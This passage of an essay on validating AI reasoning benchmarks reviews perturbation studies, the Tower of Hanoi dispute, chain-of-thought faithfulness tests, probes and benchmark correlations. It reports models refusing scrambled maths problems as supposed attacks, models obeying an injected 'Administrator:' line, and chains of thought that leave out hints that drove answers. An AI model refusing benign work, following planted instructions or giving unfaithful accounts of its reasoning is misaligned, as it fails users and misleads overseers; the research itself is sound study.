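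### GSM-Symbolic and later alterations

The best-known experiment of this type is GSM-Symbolic. Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, the set of school word problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 questions. They also made harder versions with one or two extra conditions, and versions with a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

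The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95 | 91.7 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

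Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot genuinely reason and instead try to copy reasoning steps from their training data. The first two columns hardly support this for the stronger models. GPT-4o did equally well on the new questions, so it cannot have relied on remembering the old answers. The irrelevant clauses are better evidence, because a model that turns every number into an operation has not understood the problem about the kiwis. But children also make this mistake, and Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test any children on these questions.

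The drops on new names and numbers are also less certain than they first looked. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated that part of the experiment with 20 of the models. It treated the 50 versions of a question as related, since a model that can solve one version will usually solve the others. On this analysis, only 8 of the 20 models' scores changed significantly. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not significant under different statistical assumptions, which they don't accept.

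Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. After they accounted for this, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. One small model, phi-2, did worse on the new questions when it had to calculate in words but not when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic, so its problem was probably arithmetic rather than reliance on memorized questions. Learned patterns were the only explanation the researchers could find for just two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B.

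A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, particularly when it is measured on only 100 original questions. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' table, 22 of the 25 models did worse on the new versions. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models all answered the same questions and five pairs have identical figures for the new versions, which looks like a copying error. Długosz and colleagues also tested small, old models, so their results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

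Researchers have since tried many more kinds of alteration. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) turned the same 100 questions into 4,473 tests and gave them to four models from 2024 and 2025. Six kinds of alteration, including rewording, misspellings and irrelevant sentences, kept the answer the same, and each had up to five levels of severity. Golsefid counted a model as collapsed when its accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the original questions, so a model that started at 95% collapsed when it fell below 76%.

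The stronger models coped well with changes in wording, spelling and layout. All four models did very badly when the question also contained conflicting instructions, such as a line beginning "Administrator:". A model that obeys such a line has misjudged which instructions to follow, but hasn't necessarily failed at mathematical reasoning. All four also did badly on a seventh kind of alteration, which gave the question an impossible premise. They calculated an answer instead of pointing out that there wasn't one. These errors are harder to explain without a failure of reasoning, although another language model graded the responses and may have made mistakes.

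*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder questions. It disguised AIME problems in 13 ways, for example by reversing the word order or mixing the words of two problems, and told the models how to undo the disguise. GPT-5.4's score fell by an average of only 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, while the scores of two models with downloadable weights, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, fell by 53% and 47%. Claude 4.6 Opus's score fell by 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attack. From the scores alone, Claude would seem to reason about as badly as Nemotron.

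A model that decodes a disguised problem can then recall the answer, so the small drops in score for GPT-5.4 and Gemini do not rule out memorization. The other models' large drops may have come from the decoding, which is easy for a person with a pencil but hard for a system that reads text in chunks of several letters. Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid but 65% when it ran up and down the columns, although the mathematics was the same.

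Mathematicians can also design edits for a particular problem. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that edits based on expert knowledge of one competition problem lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate from 70% to 20% without changing the correct answer. The drop is large, but it concerns only one problem. If the rates came from ten attempts at each version, for example, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Edits that exploit mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions may also make a problem harder for people.

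### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, instead used puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. In another puzzle, River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

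Shojaee and colleagues tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. Every model did well on small puzzles, but accuracy fell to almost zero above a certain size. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general reasoning abilities.

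The most damaging criticism concerned River Crossing. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so Shojaee and colleagues had marked models as failing puzzles that were impossible to solve. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general rule that a boat for k people, where k is three or less, can take at most 2k − 1 pairs across, which is five pairs for a boat of three. Shojaee and colleagues removed the larger puzzles from their revised paper, but replied that the error does not explain the collapse because most models were already failing with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

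Lawsen also argues that models failed the Tower of Hanoi because they could not write out such long answers. Each move takes about ten tokens (words or parts of words), and the limit was 64,000. That is enough for twelve disks, which need 4,095 moves or about 41,000 tokens, but not for thirteen, which need about 82,000. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, but suggests that they chose to stop early, quoting one that said it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models had usually made a mistake long before they stopped. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at about move 40 of 255.

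A third possibility is that the models knew what to do but made occasional slips. A model that made each move correctly 99% of the time would solve the puzzle with five disks on 73% of attempts (.99³¹), with eight disks on 8% and with ten disks almost never. Its score would collapse even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same. Shojaee and colleagues tested one source of slips by removing the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words, and the model's score still collapsed. Claude also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but sometimes failed before move 50 with 12. We would not expect this from a constant rate of slips, though it could happen by chance in a few attempts.

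Lawsen then asked several models to write a program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This shows the models could state the method, but they may have remembered the program, which is a standard exercise in computer science courses. Shojaee and colleagues make the same objection to letting models use tools.

The two sides were partly measuring different things. A model that writes a correct program without having memorized it has done well if reasoning means finding a method, but it may fail if reasoning means carrying out every step correctly, as Lawrence and Maasch define it. The puzzle results support the narrower claim that models from early 2025 could not reliably carry out long sequences of moves in text, but they do not show why.

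Later experiments dealt with some of the objections. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution, and no more than eight disks, so that length limits would not matter. *LEAD* (2026) gave models the best strategy and required them to state the position of all the pieces after each move. This made it possible to distinguish choosing the wrong move from choosing the right move but losing track of where the pieces are.

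### Newly written questions

Writing new questions is the most direct way to rule out memorized ones. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* compared the models' scores on published questions with their scores on new ones written by experts, and found no detectable difference. This counts against contamination as the reason for the high scores on the published questions. But the models got nearly everything right, so any difference would have been hard to detect. The new questions may also have required the same textbook facts as the old ones.

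Zimmerman and colleagues went further by inventing rules that conflict with ordinary language. They were testing the idea that language models are "stochastic parrots", which in its strong form means that the models only recombine surface patterns from their training text. They described each invented language in plain English, without examples, and collected 50 responses per rule from GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen, running Qwen both with and without its reasoning mode.

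One test used letter pairs that are rare in English. When the prompt listed these pairs but asked for an ordinary English story, they made up about 0.2% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical response. When the prompt described them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, they made up 57%. GPT-4o was therefore not just repeating unusual letters from the prompt. The difference was clear for every model except Llama. In another test, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb to every verb. All of them chose less closely related verbs when the instructions said the two should be unrelated.

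The translation tasks were the most demanding. The first combined about 15 rules. For example, the ending "-qw" marked the past tense in one language and the future tense in the other, so a model that copied the endings would get the tenses wrong. All the models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did, but this is weak evidence of reasoning, because copying some endings from the prompt would also bring an answer closer. Qwen, in its reasoning mode, sometimes produced the exact translation. This is much stronger evidence, because neither memory of the test nor copying from the prompt can plausibly explain it.

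The results were much worse on a second translation task, which had about 17 rules and replaced letters with numbers and punctuation marks. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen's typical score in reasoning mode was .65. GPT-4o came next with .06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Two extra rules seem unlikely to explain such a large drop, so the unfamiliar symbols probably mattered. If people had tried both tasks, it would be easier to judge whether the symbols made the task harder in itself or only for models trained mostly on ordinary text.

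Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models can apply some abstract rules they have only read about. A few exact translations are enough to support that conclusion, but not to show that a model applies such rules reliably. Zimmerman and colleagues also say that their results do not show human-like understanding in the models, let alone reasoning.

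## Checking how a model reaches its answers

Qwen's exact translation of a sentence into an invented language could not have come from memory, but nobody could see how the model reached it. Response-process evidence is evidence of how a test-taker reaches an answer, and *Response process validity of three patient reported outcome measures* lists it among five recommended sources of validity evidence. Examiners collected it from people long before anyone needed it for AI models.

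### Evidence from people

In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking while they answer, and the interviewer stays quiet while they keep talking. If two students get the penicillin question right, their comments may show that one knew amoxicillin is a penicillin and the other only noticed that the two names end the same way.

Similar cases occur in real studies. *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing* describes trainee paediatricians who wrote down their reasons while taking a test of how well doctors interpret clinical data. Their explanations could reveal wrong reasoning behind a correct answer, or sound reasoning behind an answer that earned less credit.

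However, talking while answering may disturb the thinking. In *Dual processing theory and expertsʼ reasoning*, experts explained their reasoning immediately after finishing the questions, so that talking would not interfere with quick, intuitive answers. The researchers then classified each answer as intuitive, analytic, a mixture of the two, or a guess. People who explain themselves afterwards may have forgotten what they did, or may give a neater reason than the one they used.

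Think-aloud studies are usually small because they take a lot of time. *Testing that Makes You Think* used 16 medical and nursing students, and *Problem‐solving strategies used in anatomical multiple‐choice questions* began with ten interviews of 40 to 60 minutes before collecting 82 written accounts. A study of this size can show that a shortcut exists, but it may miss one that few people use. If one test taker in ten relies on a shortcut, a sample of 16 has a 19% chance (.9¹⁶) of including no one who uses it.

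Response times are much easier to collect. A student who answers a four-step algebra problem in three seconds has probably remembered the answer or guessed. A slow answer is harder to interpret, because the student may have been reasoning, rereading the question or daydreaming.

Wrong answers can help show how a student reached them. A child who writes 52 − 38 = 26 and 71 − 25 = 54 may be subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column. If so, the child should answer 24 for 63 − 47 instead of 16. A teacher who predicts that mistake and then sees the child make it has good evidence of the method. The planners of the 1977 MCAT knew of a format that recorded the steps a student took, but they set it aside as not ready for national use.

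### Hints that a chain of thought leaves out

A model's chain of thought looks like a think-aloud transcript, and it costs almost nothing to collect. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. The commonest test of this uses a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is doxycycline."
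3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how often the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

If the hint changes the model's answer to 40 of the 200 medical questions and the chain of thought mentions the hint in 10 of those, the faithfulness rate is 25%. The rate covers only those 40 answers and does not show how the model reached the other 160.

Anthropic ran the best-known such experiments in 2025, with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models were least likely to mention a hint saying they had chosen the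 option in an earlier conversation (35.5%) and most likely to mention one that claimed to come from a stolen answer key (79.4%).

These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test, as the results for DeepSeek-R1 show. The figure of 59% comes from Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*

| Experiment | How often DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint |
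|---|---|
| Anthropic (rate as given by Young) | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | 59% |
| Young | 74.8% |

Young suggests that the last figure is higher than Anthropic's because the hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge accepted more responses as acknowledgments. The choice of judge can also change how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 98.9% of hints by one of Young's two methods, more than any other model, but 68.3% by the other, which put it seventh. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable. In one, Chua and Evans found that a DeepSeek model without training in extended reasoning described the cue only 7% of the time, so this training probably makes chains of thought more informative.

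If a hint changed an answer and the chain of thought doesn't mention it, the chain of thought is an incomplete account of what caused the answer. But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that it can still be faithful. The hint might lead a model to look again at an option and find a reason for it, which the model then reports accurately. Some changes of answer may also be unrelated to the hint. On a question with four options, a model that abandons the right answer at random will land on the hinted option one time in three.

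A validator also cannot apply a rate of 25% to a benchmark that contains no hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that hint tests plant one known cue and measure one predefined behaviour. It also describes unfaithful reasoning without any hint, such as a model that answers "Yes" both to "Is X > Y?" and to "Is Y > X?" and justifies each answer. Such examples do not show how often the problem occurs on a particular benchmark.

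A validator should at least read the model's chain of thought, because the explanation that the model gives to users is a poor substitute. In a rough keyword count by Young, words related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers.

### Changing a written step

Another test is to alter one step and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model solves the problem about Ana's pencils by writing "4 × 12 = 48" and then "48 − 15 = 33". A researcher changes the first step to "4 × 12 = 58", deletes the rest and has the model continue from there. The model used the altered step if it answers 43, and ignored or corrected the error if it still answers 33.

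Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, did this more than 21,000 times with Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. They used questions the model had answered correctly in at least three steps.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before the change | Error carried through to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (examination questions) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
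| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the benchmark was for the model, the more its answers depended on the written steps. The kind of change does not explain this. When Jia and Mu altered numbers in harder arithmetic problems, the error carried through to the answer 64.5% of the time.

On GSM8K, they report that the model silently ignored the change in 94.5% of cases. This figure is less reliable because another language model had to judge whether each answer had ignored the change silently or corrected it. Depending on its instructions, that model classified between 4% and 89% of all the answers that recovered from a change as silent. The rates in the table did not vary this way, and two human annotators agreed in every case they checked on whether an error had carried through.

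A model that ignores a false step may still have reasoned. The original question is still there, so the model may have recalculated 4 × 12 without writing it down. But the GSM8K result does show that the written steps aren't proof of how the model got the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier findings that chains of thought tend to be faithful when the model needs them to do well. They are therefore better evidence on questions that are hard for the model. Jia and Mu tested only three small models, and errors carried through less often in the one trained specifically to reason, so a validator should repeat the test on the model and benchmark in question.

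### The rules models give for their answers

Researchers can also ask a model to state the rule behind its answer. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute did this with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must find the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), the group gave 480 of these puzzles to three models, with each colour written as a number from 0 to 9. They compared the models' rules with rules that people had given in an earlier study.

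In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the colours that occur least often, sort their code numbers and take the second smallest. This rule gave the right answer only because of how the colours happened to be numbered. For an invented row coded 1, 4, 6, both rules give 4. For 4, 1, 6, the middle colour is 1, but Claude's rule still gives 4.

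Beger and colleagues called a rule intended if it captured the idea behind the puzzle, unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, and wrong if it did not fit them. The last four columns show the share of correct grids that came with each kind of rule.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended | Unintended | Wrong | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
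| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Judged by output alone, o3 did slightly better than people. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 7% of people's. The size of this gap is uncertain because many of the human rules were missing or unclear. Excluding those cases, the human figure is 8.9%. If all of them had been unintended or wrong, it would be 26%, about the same as o3's and higher than Claude's.

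The people saw pictures, and might also have used numerical shortcuts if they had seen numbers. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They challenge the assumption that a high score on the numerical version shows humanlike abstraction. The models' own rules are enough evidence for that challenge, provided that the rules reflect how the models solved the puzzles.

There is some evidence that a model's stated rule describes how it found its answer. In the numerical version, the rule matched the grid the model produced in 92% to 98% of cases, whether or not the grid was correct. A model could still find a grid in one way and describe it in another. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule stayed in the same category for only about 55% of them, although the overall percentage of rules in each category hardly changed. Stated rules are therefore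 better evidence of how often a model uses unintended patterns across a benchmark than of how it solved a particular puzzle.

A preliminary experiment in the same paper also tested the explanation by replacing the digits with symbols such as "?" and "&". GPT-5.2's score on ARC-AGI-1, a related and harder set of puzzles, fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. We would expect this drop if the model had been treating the digits as numbers, though unfamiliar symbols may also make the grids harder to read.

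Checking the rules a model states can raise the estimate of its ability as well as lower it. When o3 saw the puzzles as images, it produced the right grid 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. Many of its errors came from misreading the picture or drawing the new grid incorrectly. A validator who looked only at the grids would have underestimated o3's ability to find the rules.

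### Changing a step inside the model

Between reading a question and writing an answer, a language model computes large sets of numbers called activations. Some researchers search these activations for steps that the model doesn't write down. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To complete this by reasoning, a model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then recall his mother's name. Yang and colleagues looked for signs of both steps.

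In 2025, researchers at Anthropic went further and changed the middle step. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have learned only that "Austin" often follows "capital" and "Dallas". The researchers found a pattern of activity that represented Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California and left the prompt unchanged, the model answered "Sacramento".

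If the model had only associated Dallas with Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have produced the capital of California. The experiment therefore shows that the model can use the state as an intermediate step, and that changing this step changes the answer. This evidence is more direct than any from hint tests or stated rules, and it is the kind that Borsboom's account of validity requires, because it shows that something inside the model causes the response.

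It doesn't show that the intermediate step is the only route to "Austin". Jia and Mu cite earlier work in which models solved problems by a shortcut and step by step at the same time. Recalling two facts in sequence is also much simpler than solving a graduate-level physics problem. Jia and Mu describe this type of analysis as labour-intensive and limited to individual examples, so nobody can yet do it for every item in a benchmark. A validator could analyse a random sample of items, but would need access to the model's activations, which companies rarely give outsiders.

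A method that takes fewer resources is to train a probe, a small program that predicts something about the model from its activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from activations partway through the chain of thought. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, well before another model could by reading the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer became predictable more gradually, especially in DeepSeek-R1. The probes could also predict the answer earlier in larger models.

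A probe can show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. Boppana and colleagues therefore also interrupted the models and made them answer at once, and got similar results. These findings suggest that much of the text a model writes on easy questions comes after its answer is fixed. This fits what Jia and Mu found by altering steps.

Probes and similar methods cover far more cases than the Dallas experiment but support weaker conclusions. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) compared activations across 1,600 new grid puzzles. In the middle layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the activations for two puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, were closer together than those for two puzzles with different operations 73.4% of the time (chance is 50%). Matching the puzzles for visual similarity lowered this only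 to 71.6%. The model evidently represents the operations in some form. But Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that it relies on these representations to solve the puzzles, and suggest altering the representations to find out.

### When models show less of their reasoning

According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If a model writes out its steps for only 60 of the 200 medical questions, a validator can test its chain of thought only on those 60, which are unlikely to be typical of the rest. The validator could instruct the model to show its steps on the other 140, but a model that doesn't need the steps may write text that has little to do with its answer. The remaining sources are the model's stated rules, which are easy to obtain but hard to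 verify, and internal evidence, which is hard to obtain but easier to verify.

### Whether right answers are enough

Someone who defines reasoning by its results may object that how a model reaches its answers doesn't matter if it keeps answering new problems correctly. I agree if the developer claims only that the model solves new problems of a stated kind. The best evidence for that claim is the model's results on a large random sample of such problems.

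The developer still has to collect enough answers. Mondorf and colleagues included ten test grids for each of their new puzzles. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. One correct grid is weak evidence that the model will solve the next one. Solving nine grids out of ten doesn't prove that the model has the wrong rule either, because a model that had the right rule and carried it out correctly 90% of the time would solve all ten in only 35% of cases (.9¹⁰).

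The objection is weaker when the claim extends to unfamiliar tasks. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) asked five models to use the rules of 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in five ways: writing a program for the rule, judging whether examples followed it, inventing an example, repairing a faulty one, and working backwards from an output. The share of puzzles on which a model passed all five tasks was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than the share for which it produced a correct grid. Kimi K2.5 produced fewer correct grids than MiniMax M2.5 (63% against 73%) but passed all five tasks almost twice as often (39% against 21%).

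Part of the drop comes from requiring success on all five tasks, since a model with a 90% chance of success on each of five independent tasks would pass them all only 59% of the time. Nobody gave the five tasks to people, so we don't know how many people who can solve a puzzle would pass all five. But the models sometimes wrote a correct program for a rule and then, in a separate conversation, gave an answer that broke the rule. A model that produced a correct grid could not always use the rule in other ways.

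Testing more widely is often good advice, and one could argue that it makes studying the process unnecessary, since the five tasks are just more new problems. But process evidence helps a tester decide which new problems to set. For example, anyone who has read Claude's rule about code numbers knows to rearrange the colours. Process evidence also helps when wide testing is impossible, such as when the situations that matter are rare or dangerous, although a hint test on examination questions would be little help there.

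Correct answers cannot show whether a claim about the process itself, such as "the model deduces the answer" or "the model uses humanlike abstractions", is true. They can rule out particular explanations, such as memorization, but Claude's grid was correct even though the rule it stated was not the intended one. The developer needs evidence of how the same model reached its answers on a fair sample of the benchmark's items. The Dallas experiment would support a claim of two-step reasoning about that prompt, but not about 200 medical questions.

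## Comparing the benchmark with other measures

Evidence about how a model reaches its answers is slow to collect, and most of it covers one model at a time. Scores are much easier to get, and a developer can use them to compare a benchmark with other tests. If a benchmark measures deduction, its scores should correlate with scores on other deduction tests (convergent evidence) and correlate less with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant evidence).

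### Predicting the pattern of correlations

Suppose a developer claims the 400 ordering puzzles measure deduction. The developer needs at least two other deduction tests in formats unlike the puzzles', since tests can agree simply because models answer them in the same way. The developer also needs tests of rival explanations for the scores. A knowledge test is useful because some models may do better on the puzzles only from having trained on more text, and an instruction-following test because a model can lose points by giving its answer in the wrong form. One of these two tests should share the puzzles' format, to show how much agreement the format alone produces.

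Before looking at any scores, the developer should write down the expected pattern. A reasonable prediction is that the puzzles' correlation with each deduction test will be at least .15 higher than their correlation with either of the other tests. The table gives two invented sets of correlations with the puzzles.

| Other test | What it shares with the puzzles | Supports the claim | Does not support it |
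|---|---|---|---|
| Deductions from a contract, written as a paragraph | Deduction | .78 | .55 |
| Logical proofs, checked by a program | Deduction | .74 | .52 |
| Trivia, answered in a word or two | Short answers | .45 | .81 |
| Following instructions about page layout | Neither | .40 | .60 |

In the supporting set, even the smallest gap (.74 − .45 = .29) exceeds the predicted margin. In the other set, puzzle scores correlate most strongly with trivia scores. Both tests may depend on recall, or both may favour models that are good at answering briefly without written working. A knowledge test answered in paragraphs would help to distinguish these explanations.

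Real results are often less clear than either set. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks labelled as reasoning agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks as with one another. Desai and colleagues then tried to predict models' answers to individual questions, giving each model either one ability score for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each. On a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect, separate scores improved the predictions by .011 when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by .016 when both were reasoning benchmarks. Two reasoning benchmarks therefore had no more in common than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark.

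The prompts may be partly responsible. When a benchmark gave credit only for an exact label, the researchers told models to reply with nothing else, for example "only with a number". This may have kept some models from working through the steps, which would make a reasoning benchmark more like a test of recall.

Their study also shows why the choice of formats matters. Among benchmarks labeled as tests of reasoning, comprehension or refusal (declining harmful requests), they estimated that a shared score format raised the correlation between two benchmarks more than a shared label did, with coefficients of .275 and .138. Benchmarks that used another language model as the judge were especially likely to give similar results.

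Desai and colleagues propose a test of whether a benchmark has the wrong label. They average the strength of its correlations with benchmarks of the ability they suspect it measures, then subtract the average for benchmarks that share its current label. In the unfavourable set above, the result for "knowledge" is .81 − .535 = .275, so the puzzles look more like a knowledge test than a deduction test. In a real example, BBQ uses questions about ambiguous social situations to detect bias, but its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by .15 (95% interval .07 to .23). A model can choose a stereotyped answer because it is biased, or because it wrongly treats the passage as settling the question.

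Comparing the puzzles with a group of tests is safer than comparing them with one established test, because few AI benchmarks have been checked for validity. If the puzzles correlate weakly with a single deduction benchmark, that benchmark may be the faulty one.

### Correcting for unreliable scores

Chance makes two sets of scores agree less than the abilities behind them do. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the puzzles correlate .60 with another deduction test, and the reliabilities are .80 and .75, the corrected correlation is

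.60 / √(.80 × .75) = .60 / .775 = .77

The developer can estimate a benchmark's reliability by splitting its items at random into two halves and correlating the models' scores on them. Half a test is less reliable than the whole, so if the correlation between the halves is h, the reliability of the whole is 2h / (1 + h). For example, if the correlation is .67, the reliability is 1.34 / 1.67 = .80.

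This correction can change which test correlates most strongly with the puzzles. Suppose the puzzles also correlate .65 with a knowledge test whose reliability is .95. That is higher than their .60 correlation with the deduction test, but after correction it becomes .65 / √(.80 × .95) = .75, slightly below the deduction test's .77. The knowledge test's uncorrected correlation was higher only because that test was more reliable. The difference of .02 is still far too small to support the claim about deduction.

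The correction removes only the effect of chance. If two benchmarks agree because they share a format or because models trained on both, the corrected figure includes that agreement and is less accurate than the uncorrected one. The correction can also produce an impossible correlation. An observed correlation of .70 with estimated reliabilities of .60 and .70 becomes 1.08, which means that at least one estimate is wrong. If nearly every model scores above 95% on a benchmark, chance will account for much of the remaining variation, and a harder benchmark will help more than a correction.

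### Correcting for general progress

Newer and larger models do better on almost everything, so two benchmarks can correlate strongly even if they measure different abilities. A partial correlation estimates how well two scores agree among models with the same general capability. For benchmarks 1 and 2 and a general capability score g, it is

(r₁₂ − r₁g × r₂g) / √((1 − r₁g²)(1 − r₂g²))

Suppose that two reasoning benchmarks correlate .90 with each other and that each correlates .92 with the general score. With the general score held constant, their partial correlation is (.90 − .92²) / (1 − .92²) = .0536 / .1536, or about .35. The two benchmarks share 81% of their variation (.90²) across all models, but only about 12% (.35²) among models of equal general capability.

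This result is very sensitive to small errors. If the correlations with the general score were .95 instead of .92, the partial correlation would be −.03, and the evidence that the benchmarks share anything specific would disappear.

A general score is easy to find. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for placing models and benchmarks on one scale, even when different models have taken different tests. The research group Epoch AI uses this method to combine 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives models higher scores for doing well on harder benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations*, individual benchmarks have a median correlation of .90 with the index, so the .92 in the example is realistic.

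However, the developer has to leave the two benchmarks under study out of the general score. In the extreme case, where the general score is the average of those two, a model that scores above its own average on one must score equally far below it on the other. The partial correlation is then −1 whatever the benchmarks measure.

A milder form of this problem affects *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Krakauer took the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and removed the main component the benchmarks shared. The remaining correlations averaged −.24, which Krakauer interprets as a sign of specialized abilities hidden by general ones. But when five tests contribute equally to a component, removing it pushes the average correlation towards −1/4 by arithmetic alone. The individual pairs are more informative. MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science)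 still correlated .59, and GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming test, correlated .53. These pairs may reflect two kinds of ability, but they may also reflect difficulty, since models reached high scores on GSM8K and HumanEval earlier than on the other two.

Holding general capability constant can also remove too much. If newer models do better at everything because they reason better, then reasoning is part of general capability, and the correction removes what the developer wants to measure. A low partial correlation therefore doesn't prove that the benchmarks fail to measure reasoning, but it does mean that their agreement is no reason to call what they measure "reasoning" instead of "general capability".

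### How much one general factor explains

Researchers used factor analysis on the MCAT, and others have since applied it, or the related method of principal components, to many sets of AI benchmarks. Most of the benchmark studies found one dominant factor.

Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of .73 between pairs of benchmarks in a set of 17. The median was .79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and .68 for pairs in different categories (one paragraph on Epoch's page swaps these figures). A shared category is therefore a weak guide to how well two benchmarks will agree. Some pairs had as few as five models in common.

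Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the main component accounts for about half the variation in benchmark scores. A smaller component, of borderline significance, separated Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's. The Claude models were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which may have shaped some of the pattern.

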